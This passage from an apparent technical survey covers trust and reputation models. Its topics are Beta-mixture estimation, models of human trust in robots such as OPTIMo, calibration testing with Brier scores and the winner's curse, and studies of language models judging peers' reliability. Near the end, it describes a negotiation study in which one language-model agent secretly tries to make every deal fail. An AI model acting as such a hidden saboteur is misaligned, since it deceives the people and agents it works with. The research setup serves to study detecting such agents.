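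In *Behind the Curtain*, Hang, Kalia and Singh study how much a client gains from seeing some of the members' own results. They rate quality from 0 to 1 and model a composite service's ratings as a mixture of Beta distributions, one for each constituent. They use expectation maximisation to estimate each constituent's quality and its "responsibility", the share of the ratings that comes from it. The mixture suits a travel site that books each flight through one of two airlines, but works less well for a two-member team, where every report depends on both members.

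In simulations, two constituents with average qualities of 0.1 and 0.5 worked on 500 jobs, and their results were combined in four ways. When the client could not see the constituents' individual results, the method worked well if each combined result came from just one constituent, and less well if it was the sum or product of both. If the composite always took the better result, its results gave very little information about the poor constituent, whose work was rarely used. When the client could see half of the constituents' results, the prediction error was below 0.15 in every case, and the estimate for the poor constituent usually improved most. A competing method by Nepal and colleagues generally did worse, but it was given none of the constituents' results in that comparison.

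Hang and colleagues also point out that if a good airline becomes bad while a bad one becomes good, and the site uses each equally often, the site's overall quality does not change. A client that sees only the overall quality may never notice, so discounting old results faster would not help.

The client can get a complete record of both members of its own team by inspecting only the failures. If a report is acceptable only when both members do their part, every acceptable report counts as a success for each of them. In 100 jobs, the client therefore has to examine the retriever's documents and the analyst's draft only for the 24 reports that failed. Judging the analyst by those 24 jobs alone would make it look less reliable than it is, because it is at fault in 83% of them.

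## Modelling a person's trust in a team of robots

So far the truster has calculated trust from outcomes. People who supervise machines form their trust without a formula, and they can trust a machine more or less than its reliability warrants. Someone who distrusts a reliable robot takes over work it would have done well, and someone who trusts an unreliable one misses its mistakes. The models in this section estimate how much a person trusts the machines, whether or not that trust is justified.

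Suppose the client puts a human editor in charge of its three agents. On each job, the editor can leave the agents alone or take over. In the earlier networks, an arrow ran from the agent's hidden reliability to the outcomes the client observed. Here the hidden state is the editor's trust. An arrow runs into it from the agents' performance, and arrows run from it to the observations, which are the editor's takeovers and any trust ratings the editor gives.

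If the editor takes over 10% of jobs when trusting the team and 60% when distrusting it, and both states are equally likely at first, one takeover raises the probability of distrust to 0.86. A job left alone raises the probability of trust only to 0.69. If the editor was too busy to look, leaving the job alone shouldn't change the estimate.

If the analyst has a reliability of 0.9 and the editor's trust is 0.5, the client should base its hiring decision on 0.9 rather than adopt the editor's trust as its own. Chen and colleagues (2018) studied a robot that clears a table with a person and chooses what to pick up next partly from an estimate of the person's trust. They found that maximising trust does not necessarily improve the team's performance. A person with too much trust will let the robot attempt things it can't do.

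### OPTIMo

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, in 2015. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes it in full and updates the results. OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network for one person supervising one robot. In the main test, the robot was a simulated drone that followed coastlines, roads and forest paths, and the supervisor could take over the steering with a gamepad.

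Write tₖ for the supervisor's trust at step k, from 0 to 1, and pₖ for the drone's performance, which falls when its software cannot find the line it is meant to follow. The model gives tₖ a normal distribution, cut off at 0 and 1, around

tₖ₋₁ + b + c·pₖ + d·(pₖ − pₖ₋₁).

The model predicts trust from its previous level, current performance, any change in performance and a steady drift, given by the constant b. It then corrects this prediction using three kinds of observation.

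- *Takeovers.* These are more likely when trust is low or has just fallen. A separate term covers other reasons for taking over, such as a switch to a new target.
- *Button presses.* The supervisor can report that trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. The model allows for some wrong presses.
- *Ratings.* After each short session, the supervisor marks a level of trust on a scale. The model treats this as tₖ plus random noise.

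The calculation alternates between predicting and correcting, like the filter for the hidden Markov model, but it divides trust into 300 bins instead of two states.

Xu personalises the model by fitting its weights to each person's sessions with a form of expectation maximisation. For one participant, with three-second steps, this gave b = −0.0089, c = 0.0153 and d = 0.0029. Trust rose by 0.0064 per step while the drone worked, fell by 0.0118 at the first failure, and fell by 0.0089 at each further one. Takeovers were very informative about this person's trust, because the model's probability of a takeover was 0.996 if trust was steady at 0.80 but only 0.004 if it was steady at 0.87.

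With these weights, the gains outweigh the losses if the drone works in more than 58% of steps, and predicted trust eventually climbs almost to 1 unless new observations lower it. Below 58%, it sinks towards 0. The model therefore cannot predict that this person will settle at moderate trust in a drone that works 70% of the time.

Xu tested OPTIMo on 21 roboticists, using five sessions from each for training and five for testing. The main baseline was ARMAV, a 1992 model by Lee and Moray that predicts trust as a linear function of recent performance and failures. The table shows the root mean squared error, which measures the typical gap between predicted and reported trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

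| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| OPTIMo, 150-second steps | 0.12 |
| OPTIMo, 3-second steps | 0.16 |
| ARMAV, one model for all participants | 0.14 |
| ARMAV, a separate model for each participant | 0.27 |

Both ARMAV results used a measure of performance that a working robot would not usually have. Without it, the personal version's error was 0.32. OPTIMo clearly beat the personal version, probably because five ratings per person are too few to fit a model and because OPTIMo could also learn from takeovers and button presses. Its lead over the shared version was small, and the three-second version did slightly worse. Xu tuned some settings on the same participants, so errors for new people could be higher. Adding up the button presses gave a score that correlated significantly with the ratings of 38% of participants, compared with 33% for OPTIMo, but this score cannot predict the rating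 itself.

### Counting failures more heavily than successes

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, adapt the Beta count to model a person's trust in a robot. Each success by the robot adds w_s to α, each failure adds w_f to β, and predicted trust is α/(α + β). The weights and the starting values of α and β differ from person to person. For most people in their data, a failure counted for more than a success (w_f > w_s).

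Under this model, trust settles as experience accumulates. For a robot with reliability r, it approaches

r·w_s / [r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f].

In one illustration, Guo and Yang set w_s to 20 and w_f to 50. With these weights, trust would settle at 0.78 for a robot with a reliability of 0.9, and at 0.48 for one with a reliability of 0.7. More experience would never close the gap between trust and reliability. The client's own count weights successes and failures equally, so it approaches the true reliability.

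To fit the model to a new person, Guo and Yang start with a prior learned from earlier participants and find the four numbers that best explain the new person's ratings. They treat each rating as a draw from the current Beta distribution, which gets narrower with every job. With the weights above and a reliability of 0.9, ratings after 100 jobs should have a standard deviation of about 0.01, but few people can report their own trust that precisely. OPTIMo avoids this problem by modelling the noise in the ratings separately from the stability of trust.

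The test used data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials. They steered four simulated drones and checked the drones' images for threats, with help from an automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. For each person, the model learned its prior from the other 38, then used that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its average error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for ARMAV and 0.139 for OPTIMo. However, Guo and Yang ran OPTIMo without data on takeovers, which are among its most useful evidence. They also did not compare their model with a baseline that repeats the person's last rating, which might do well because most people's trust settled after the early trials.

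The timing of the ratings affected the error. About nine extra ratings spread over the later trials reduced it from 0.072 to 0.064, while ten extra at the start reduced it only to 0.071. With one rating every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085. But asking for ratings frequently can lead to mistaken answers. Xu's interface prompted people to press a trust button every five to ten seconds, and several said they had pressed the wrong one by accident.

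Some people did not fit the model. Guo and Yang sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed performance and then settled, "oscillators", whose trust kept fluctuating, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low. One of the two sorting measures was the model's own prediction error, so membership in the first group depended partly on how well the model fit. The disbelievers are a more serious problem for any model driven by performance, because four participants reported almost no trust throughout even though the detector was right most of the time.

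Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, look for a compromise between one model per person and one for everybody. Their 51 participants supervised a simulated formation of robots searching for survivors. A wider formation moved faster but was more likely to miss survivors. Their model, which is not Bayesian, uses one linear rule when performance is good and another when it is bad, so trust can fall faster than it rises. It needs a new self-report only when trust has changed noticeably. Williams and colleagues fitted the rules to individuals, to clusters of similar people and to the whole group. They suggest using the cluster version to monitor trust with few self-reports, since a system would only have to work out which cluster a new supervisor belongs to.

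### Learning from a teammate's opinion

Supervisors who work together also talk about their robots. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) argues that trust depends partly on reputation and on informal communication such as gossip. In *Enabling Team of Teams* (2023), Guo, Yang and Shi include such conversations in their Trust Inference and Propagation model, first described in *TIP* (2023). Each person has a separate α and β for each robot, and direct experience changes them as in Guo and Yang's model.

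A teammate's opinion changes them according to how far it differs from the person's own. Suppose the editor's trust in a robot is t, a colleague's trust in it is u, and the editor's trust in the colleague is v. After the editor hears the colleague's opinion,

- if u is above t, α increases by g·v·(u − t);
- if u is below t, β increases by h·v·(t − u).

The weights g and h measure how strongly the editor responds to good and bad opinions. If the editor has α = 6 and β = 4, the editor's trust is 0.60. If a colleague with v = 0.8 then reports a trust of 0.9, and g = 10, α rises by 2.4 and the editor's trust becomes 0.68.

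The formula ignores how much experience the colleague has, so an opinion based on one job counts as much as one based on a hundred. It also counts the same opinion again each time the editor hears it. Both would be mistakes in a method for estimating reliability, but a model of human trust should include them if people do react this way.

A colleague's opinion can raise the editor's trust above the colleague's own. If α and β are both 1 and g is 20, a fully trusted colleague whose trust is 0.6 would raise the editor's trust from 0.5 to 0.75. An experiment could test whether inexperienced people overreact like this.

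Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people who searched for targets with two drones. The model had a significantly smaller error than a version that learned only from direct experience. However, they fitted both versions to the same trust ratings they used to measure the error, and the full model had more adjustable parameters, so the result is only modest evidence that it would predict new ratings better.

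A later experiment supports the basic idea. In *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025), 64 people worked in pairs with two drones of different reliability over 15 sessions, and rated both the drone they had used and the one they knew only through their partner. Trust spread between partners whether they were strangers or friends, so a model should allow for teammates' opinions even in a newly formed team.

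### Trust in each robot and trust in the team

The detector in Guo and Yang's test served all four drones, and participants gave a single trust rating, which cannot show which robot a person distrusts. *A Bayesian Trust Inference Model for Human-Multi-Robot Teams* (Fooladi Mahani, Jiang and Wang, 2020) extends the dynamic Bayesian network to several robots by adding a separate hidden state for the person's trust in each one. In a simulated search mission, the model predicted people's interactions with 72.2% accuracy. How good that is depends on how often people intervene, since always predicting no intervention would do almost as well if they left the robots alone 70% of the time.

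The network in *Human-Robot Trust Integrated Task Allocation and Symbolic Motion planning* (2018) also includes the supervisor's workload and the risk of a malfunction. Workload matters because a busy supervisor may leave a distrusted robot alone, which would look like trust in a model that omits workload.

Zanone and Mohammadpour Velni (2023), in *Trust-based Performance Optimization for Human-Swarm Collaboration*, add trust in the whole team. Their simulated robots spread out to cover an area while a constant error, like a wind, pushes each one off course. They propose two networks. The first needs only a team rating F, which it divides among the robots by

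fᵢ = (2/π) · arctan[(pᵢ / p̄) · tan(πF/2)],

where pᵢ is one robot's performance and p̄ is the average. If three robots have performances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and the team gets 0.7, the formula assigns trust of 0.76 to each good robot and 0.45 to the poor one. This assumes that people trust robots in line with their performance, so it could never reveal that someone distrusts a robot that works well.

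Zanone and Mohammadpour Velni prefer the second network, which uses a rating for each robot and one for the team. Team trust has its own hidden state, so the model can represent someone who trusts every robot but doubts that they work well together. This state changes as trust does in OPTIMo, with the team's performance as the input, but the update also includes a term for the average trust in the individual robots, weighted by the area each one covers.

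They trained the model on data from ten people, who each completed two sessions, but give no prediction error for people outside the training data. Instead, they had simulated robots use the model, either to correct a robot's course when the model predicted that a person would intervene or to give less trusted robots smaller areas. The model then predicted higher team trust, but no new participants rated the result. *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (Pang and Liu, 2020) reports a study with 50 volunteers in which task performance and trust scores were both higher when a swarm used trust to adjust its response to emergencies.

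Zanone and Mohammadpour Velni do not test whether the separate team state predicts team ratings better than the individual ratings alone. Someone who rates three robots 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 might rate the team at 0.7, the average, or at 0.3, because one bad robot can spoil the job. A study could hide some team ratings and compare how well the average, the lowest rating and the team state predict them. It should also vary how much the robots depend on each other, since people may average the ratings of robots that work separately but focus on the weakest when every robot has to succeed.

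## Testing whether trust values are calibrated

Researchers can check a model of human trust against people's own ratings, but a client that decides whom to hire has to check its trust values against outcomes. The values are calibrated if jobs succeed about as often as the values predict, so about 80% of the jobs given a trust value of 0.8 should succeed. A model can rank agents correctly without being calibrated, and calibration alone doesn't ensure that a model helps the client choose between agents.

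### Ranking, calibration and decisions

Suppose a model gives a trust value of 0.9 to each of 100 jobs, and 70 of them succeed. The client gains 1 from each success and loses 4 from each failure, so it expects a gain from hiring only when the probability of success is above 0.8. At 0.9 it expects to gain 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 per job, so it hires every time. With 70 successes, it loses an average of 0.5 per job, because 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5.

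A scoring rule measures how good such forecasts were. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better. Here it is

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25.

A forecast of 0.7 would have scored 0.21. A forecast of 0.5 for every job would have scored 0.25, the same as the model, so by this measure the model did no better than a client that knew nothing. The log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what happened. It is 0.76 for the forecast of 0.9, 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.61 for a forecast of 0.7.

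Both rules are proper, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The average absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper. With 70 successes in 100 jobs, a forecast of 1 has an average difference of 0.30, while the correct forecast of 0.7 has 0.42.

Now suppose half of the jobs went to good analysts with a reliability of 0.95 and half to poor ones with a reliability of 0.45, so the average is again 70%. The table compares four models. The last column is the client's average result per job offered, including jobs for which it hires nobody.

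| Trust values for good and poor analysts | Ranks them correctly | Calibrated | Brier score | Log loss | Result per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.90 | no | no | 0.25 | 0.76 | −0.50 |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | no | yes | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.85 | yes | no | 0.23 | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| 0.95 and 0.45 | yes | yes | 0.15 | 0.44 | +0.38 |

The model with values of 0.99 and 0.85 ranks the analysts perfectly but loses as much as the one that does not distinguish between them. Ranking is enough if the client has to hire someone and only needs to pick the best candidate. With the model that always outputs 0.70, the client avoids the losses but finds no one worth hiring. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise notes that constant forecasts can be perfectly calibrated without indicating which cases are more likely to succeed.

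Murphy's decomposition, which *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) uses to evaluate panels of language models, separates these effects:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and the success rate of the jobs that received it. Resolution is the average squared gap between those success rates and the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate, and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 here. The model that always answers 0.90 scores 0.04 − 0 + 0.21, and the best model scores 0 − 0.06 + 0.21. (Murphy's name for the calibration error is "reliability", which has nothing to do with an agent's reliability.)

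If a client's stakes vary so that the gain and the loss always add up to 1, and the break-even point is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the client's average shortfall compared with perfect foresight is exactly half the Brier score. With fixed stakes, a forecasting error matters only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the break-even point. A forecast of 0.3 for jobs that succeed 70% of the time has a poor Brier score of 0.37, but it does no harm to a client whose break-even point is above 0.7, since that client should not hire at 0.7 either.

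*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports both ranking and calibration for a language model's confidence in its own actions. The model was tested in a simulated online shop, where only 7.4% of cases ended in success. Training raised the chance that a random success had higher confidence than a random failure, from 0.52 to 0.80. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and observed success, fell from 0.45 to 0.15. This is poor, because a constant forecast of 0.074 would have had no calibration error. The ranking was much more useful, as 37% of the most confident tenth of cases succeeded, compared with 7.4% overall.

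### Running the test

A client can test its own trust model in six steps.

1. *Predict first.* The client records each trust value before the job. A value calculated afterwards already contains the outcome. With a flat prior, a new analyst's value is 0.67 after one success and 0.33 after one failure, and scoring those values against that same job would give a Brier score of 0.11 to a model that knew nothing beforehand.
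2. *Hold out later periods and whole groups.* The client chooses its prior and forgetting factor on early records and tests them on later ones. If it split the jobs at random, the model could learn from jobs that came after the ones it was predicting. To find out how well the model handles a new company, the client must leave out all of that company's analysts.
3. *Draw a reliability diagram.* The client groups jobs with similar trust values and plots the share that succeeded against the average trust value. Calibrated values lie close to the diagonal.
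4. *Compute the Brier score and the log loss.*
5. *Compare with simple methods.* Plain counting and the overall success rate, applied to the same jobs, show whether the more complicated model is worth having.
6. *Change the assumptions.* The client repeats the calculation with other plausible priors and other assumptions about how failures are related.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) used held-out agents to test language models that estimate how well AI agents perform on cybersecurity benchmarks. On two benchmarks, with 20 and 23 agents, it left out one agent at a time and asked the language models to estimate that agent's success rate from the others' results. On a third, it left out one agent's result on one type of task. The estimates had expected calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, while predicting the mean of the remaining agents was off by 12.3 to 20.0 points. This comparison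 somewhat favors the language models, because expected calibration error lets overestimates and underestimates in the same group cancel out.

The points in a reliability diagram need intervals. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) describes consistency bands, which show the range of results to expect if the forecasts are calibrated, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses 90% bands by default. For 100 jobs with a trust value of 0.9, the range is 85 to 95 successes, so 70 successes is clear evidence of overconfidence. For 10 jobs, the range is 7 to 10, so 7 successes is consistent with calibration. These ranges assume that the jobs are independent. If each of 33 jobs supplies a grade for three team members whose failures have a correlation of 0.64, the 99 grades carry only about as much information as 43 independent ones. The study of agents' confidence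 in their own actions accounts for such correlation by resampling whole tasks, rather than single steps, to calculate its intervals.

Grouping can also hide errors. Suppose half the jobs in one group had a trust value of 0.72 and succeeded 88% of the time, while the other half had a trust value of 0.88 and succeeded 72%. The group's point would be on the diagonal, at 0.80. Very small groups are no better. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that if every job has its own group, the whole Brier score counts as calibration error, and that replacing forecasts with group averages changes the score. The client should therefore calculate the Brier score from the original trust values.

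Isotonic regression forms the groups from the data instead of requiring someone to choose them by hand. It sorts the jobs by trust value and merges neighbours wherever the success rate falls as the trust value rises. Suppose equal numbers of jobs had trust values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and succeeded 65%, 80%, 70% and 85% of the time, respectively. Isotonic regression would merge the 0.7 and 0.8 jobs into one group with a 75% success rate.

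Log loss penalizes extreme forecasts that turn out wrong more heavily than the Brier score does. Wang and Vassileva's network could give an image a trust value of exactly 0 because of a single bad download. If the next image were good, the Brier score for that forecast would be 1, but the log loss would be infinite. Log loss is therefore the better measure for a client for which such a surprise would be a disaster.

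Small differences in either score take a lot of data to confirm. If jobs succeed 75% of the time, a model that predicts 0.80 has a Brier score only 0.0025 worse than one that predicts 0.75. The client would need about 1,200 jobs for that difference to be twice its standard error. Replacing plain counting because another model scored slightly better on 50 jobs would be a mistake.

Changing the prior shows whether a decision depends on it. An analyst with 8 successes in 10 jobs has a trust value of 0.75 with a flat prior, 0.80 with Beta(8, 2) and 0.60 with Beta(4, 6). A client with a break-even value of 0.7 would hire it under the first two priors but not the third. With 80 successes in 100 jobs, the values are between 0.76 and 0.80, so the client would hire it under all three. Assumptions about shared failures can matter just as much. Depending on these assumptions, the trust value of the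 team whose three members must all succeed could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90. If the break-even value is 0.8, more precise estimates of each member won't settle the decision.

### What broken assumptions look like

Different faults in a model cause different gaps between trust values and success rates. The examples below use the agents and priors from earlier sections.

| Fault in the model | Jobs | Trust value | Share that succeed |
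|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior, but analysts' reliability follows Beta(8, 2) | No record yet | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| | After one failure | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| One outcome counted ten times | After a success | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| | After a failure | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Members' shared failures ignored | All three must succeed | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| | Majority vote | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Plain counting, but the analyst switches between good and bad states | After a success | 0.55 | 0.75 |
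| | After a failure | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| One count for finance and medicine | Finance | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| | Medicine | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A wrong prior mostly affects agents with short records, so its errors shrink as records grow. Double counting makes values too extreme in both directions, so the points form a line flatter than the diagonal. Invented praise would pull down only the points on the right, where the client trusted agents too much.

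The last two faults do not appear in the overall diagram. An analyst that switches states as in the hidden Markov model succeeds 55% of the time in the long run, so a plain count over a long record gives it a trust value of 0.55 for every job. This point is on the diagonal, but the client could have known much more from the previous outcome. The same happens when the client mixes finance and medicine equally. The client should therefore draw separate diagrams by previous outcome, kind of task, length of record and source of evidence.

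Grouping predictions by time since the agent's last job is also useful. In the shared-memory program of Jlassi and colleagues, trust moves halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days, so an agent with a trust value of 0.9 drops to 0.7 after a month without new outcomes. If such agents still succeed 90% of the time when they return, trust is fading too fast.

To recalibrate, the client fits a curve from trust values to observed success rates and then uses the corrected values. Isotonic regression can fit this curve, but it overfits short records. If the five jobs with the highest trust values all succeeded, it would raise those values to 1. A smoother method multiplies the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], by one constant and adds another. Multiplying by 0.29 turns 0.92 into 0.67 and 0.08 into 0.33, which corrects for the double counting in the table. But for two successes that were each counted ten times, the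 same multiplier gives 0.71 instead of the correct 0.75, so removing the duplicate reports would be better.

The client must test the corrected values on jobs that it did not use to fit the curve. The correction also cannot distinguish between agents that the model gave the same value. In the first example, it would lower 0.9 to 0.7, which would stop the losses, but the client still would not know which analysts were good.

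### Agents the client never hired

Only agents that somebody hires produce outcomes, so a client can keep underestimating a group indefinitely. A reliability diagram does not reveal this mistake. If the client hires only agents with trust values above 0.8, the diagram has no points below 0.8 and can look perfect even if agents with a trust value of 0.7 succeed 90% of the time.

Choosing the agent with the highest estimate causes a different problem, because that agent tends to be both good and lucky, so its estimate tends to be too high. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. Economists call the corresponding effect in auctions the winner's curse, since the bidder that most overestimates a lease is likely to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

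Suppose a client has 20 graded jobs from each of ten analysts and hires the one with the most successes. The table gives the average estimate for the chosen analyst in two markets, both with an average reliability of 0.8.

| | All analysts have a reliability of 0.8 | Reliability follows Beta(8, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share of successes | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Trust value with a flat prior | 0.89 | 0.93 |
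| Trust value with a Beta(8, 2) prior | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| True reliability of the chosen analyst | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The Beta(8, 2) prior removes the bias completely in the market it describes. In the other market, the prior has the right average but too much variation between analysts, so the client mistakes luck for quality. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, the client would expect to earn about 0.4 per job but would only break even.

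Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian estimates are arguably especially sensitive to the prior when the same data are used for both selection and evaluation. In the paper's 2026 version, they simulated 10,000 online experiments. Among those that passed a selection threshold, the raw estimates were too high, while Bayesian estimates with the correct prior were right on average.

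A client can overestimate the winner and still have chosen well. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the overestimate from regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one available. Regret depends only on the choice. If the client must hire one of the ten analysts, an inflated value for the best of them is harmless, but it matters when the client is deciding how much to pay or whether to hire anyone. When records differ in length, raw shares can also lead to the wrong choice. An analyst with 3 successes in 3 jobs ranks above one with 95 in 100 on raw shares, but with a flat prior their trust values are 0.80 and 0.94.

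A common remedy is to choose an agent using half of the record and estimate its reliability from the other half. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that splitting the data is not always enough. In its example, the model is accurate and calibrated on past data, yet it predicts a large benefit from a choice whose actual benefit is zero. This happens because the model's form is slightly wrong and the optimisation picks an option with little data and a large error. A client should therefore check calibration separately on the agents its model ranked first, since a model that is well calibrated across all past jobs may still be miscalibrated for those agents.

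To learn about agents it would normally reject, the client has to hire some of them. If jobs with a trust value of 0.7 succeed 70% of the time, each one loses 0.5 on average. Estimating their success rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 80 jobs, so the client would lose about 40. That is as much as it would earn from 80 jobs by an agent with a reliability of 0.9. If the model was wrong and these agents succeed 90% of the time, the client earns about 40 from the trials and finds more good suppliers.

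The client should pick the trial agents at random, because agents chosen for other reasons may not be typical. If it tries one rejected candidate in 20, each trial result should count 20 times in estimates for the whole market. To avoid relying on a bad trial report, the client can order the same job from an untested analyst and a trusted one, and use only the trusted analyst's report. This adds the untested analyst's fee.

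### What published trust models measured

Few of the trust models in earlier sections were tested for calibration. Wang and Vassileva counted successful recommendations and downloads, Teacy and colleagues measured HABIT's absolute error, and Nguyen reported DBATE's false-positive rate. A model whose trust values are all too high could still produce many successful recommendations and downloads. It would have a high false-positive rate, but neither measure would show how far off the values were.

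Simulations allow a stricter comparison, because the researcher knows the true probability for every job. The squared error that ElSalamouny uses ranks models in the same order as the expected Brier score, since the two differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the model. It penalises miscalibration, but its average doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. If the true probability is 0.7, estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 have the same squared error, but only the estimate of 0.9 would make the client in this section lose money.

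*Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) reports that researchers usually tested trust models in simulations they built themselves, under the conditions the models were designed for. It describes the Agent Reputation and Trust testbed, which hosted a series of competitions, as an attempt to set a common standard, but one that mainly tested defences against biased reports. It also notes that real data sets often contain no record of what users actually did or intended. Carbo and Molina observe that the literature has focused more on describing trust models than on evaluating and comparing them.

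Part of the reason may be that many models only compute a trust value. According to ITU's *Trust in ICT 2017* (2017), most give no guidance on how to use their values in decisions, because the other considerations differ between applications. Jelenc, Hermoso and colleagues (2013), in *Decision making matters*, argued that the evaluation should include decision making. Liu lists four open questions for Bayesian trust models: how to set the prior, how to represent several aspects of trust, how to connect trust with action, and how to transfer trust between domains. The list omits calibration, although a client that maximises expected utility depends on it.

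Many newer studies still measure only ranking. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026), for example, tests a reputation model on real data by how well it ranks reputable users above disreputable ones. This test suits a site that wants to list its best sellers first. The exceptions are mostly in work on language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports both log loss and the Brier score. (Its Brier score sums the errors over all possible answers, so with two answers it is twice the score used here.) Donaldson and colleagues' comparison of predicted and observed failure rates is another exception.

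### Language models that know whom to trust

Two studies from 2026 gave language models a history of other agents' behaviour and tested whether the models could use it. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had a model answer multiple-choice questions with the help of four peers. The model could see how each peer had answered five earlier questions, but not which answers were correct.

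Zhou and colleagues use a two-stage method. The model first receives only the history and identifies the most reliable peer. It then receives that conclusion, the new question and the peers' answers, and gives a final answer. This order prevents it from judging the peers by how convincing their latest answers sound, which earlier versions of the system tended to do. The researchers also trained the two smallest models with a reward for identifying the right peer.

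In the harder version of the test, one peer was always right and the other three gave wrong answers with plausible arguments. The table shows how often each model named the right peer when it saw the peers' answers but not their reasoning. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | GPQA (difficult science) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 96.7% | 52.5% |
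| Qwen 3-8B | 86.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 92.5% |

Anyone who knew the correct answers could have found the reliable peer after one question. Grading the peers' past answers was the hard part, which probably explains why the small models did so much worse on GPQA. Agents in a real market differ less in reliability. If the four peers had success rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, even a client that knew every answer and chose the peer with the most successes would find the best one only 53% of the time after five questions.

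Identifying the right peer did improve the final answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered 97.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly with the two-stage method and 84.4% without any history. When Zhou and colleagues made the previously reliable peer give a wrong answer, Gemini's accuracy fell to 66.7%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 78.9%, perhaps because it checked the answers more carefully. The models named a peer but never stated a probability, so the experiment cannot show whether they trusted it too much. With a flat prior, five successes in a row give a trust value of 0.86, which would justify some checking. The test sets were also small, so one GPQA question is worth 2.5 percentage points.

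In the second study, trust scores identified an untrustworthy agent but often did not improve the group's results. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents negotiate projects with five issues, each with four options. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The same agents played 20 games in a row and carried only their trust scores from one game to the next.

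The researchers compared three ways of scoring. In the free-form version, the model chose its own criteria. In the rubric version, it combined five measures, such as how often a party's rejection was decisive. In the third, a variant of the Beta reputation system, the model counted good conduct in the transcript, such as keeping a commitment, and bad conduct, such as rejecting a deal after openly endorsing it. Ordinary code then updated the score. Each game with any evidence added exactly one unit, divided between good and bad in proportion to the counts, and the code multiplied older evidence by 0.9. For example, three good events and one bad one in the first game would add 0.75 and 0.25, for a score of 1.75/3, or 0.58. Scores stayed between 1/12 and 11/12.

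In the main setting, all three methods gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, the study's two main models, the Beta variant did so in more than 89% of assessments in every condition, averaged over all 20 games. It usually ranked the saboteur correctly, but the scores it gave were 0.42 to 0.51, close to the starting value of 0.5 and too high for an agent that is meant to prevent a deal.

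Simply showing agents the scores never raised the agreement rate significantly. The table lists Grok's agreement rates in a setting with one hard bargainer and three honest agents that were more flexible. Without trust scores, the rate was 45.5%.

| | Beta variant | Rubric | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 35.5% | 37.0% | 45.0% |
| Same scores, with instructions for using them | 66.0% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
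| Instructions from the start | 68.5% | 58.0% | 68.5% |

The middle row comes from a replay, in which agents with instructions received the scores that agents without instructions had formed. The improvement over the first row is a lower bound on what Sarker and colleagues call the trust-agreement gap, the agreement lost because agents do not make the best use of the trust they already have. Agents that formed their own scores under the instructions did not do significantly better than those in the replay. Instructions with random scores, or with a score of 0.5 for everyone, did not significantly change agreement, so the agents needed both accurate scores and advice on using them. Gemini's free-form scores were the most accurate in the main setting, but no kind of score significantly changed its agreement rate there.

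The agents often failed to account for what the saboteur's low score implied for their own votes. A deal could pass with at most one rejection, so if the saboteur was certain to reject it, every honest agent had to accept. Many games failed because a hard bargainer rejected an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one. In just 0.8% of these cases, the bargainer recognised in its reasoning that its own vote was decisive.

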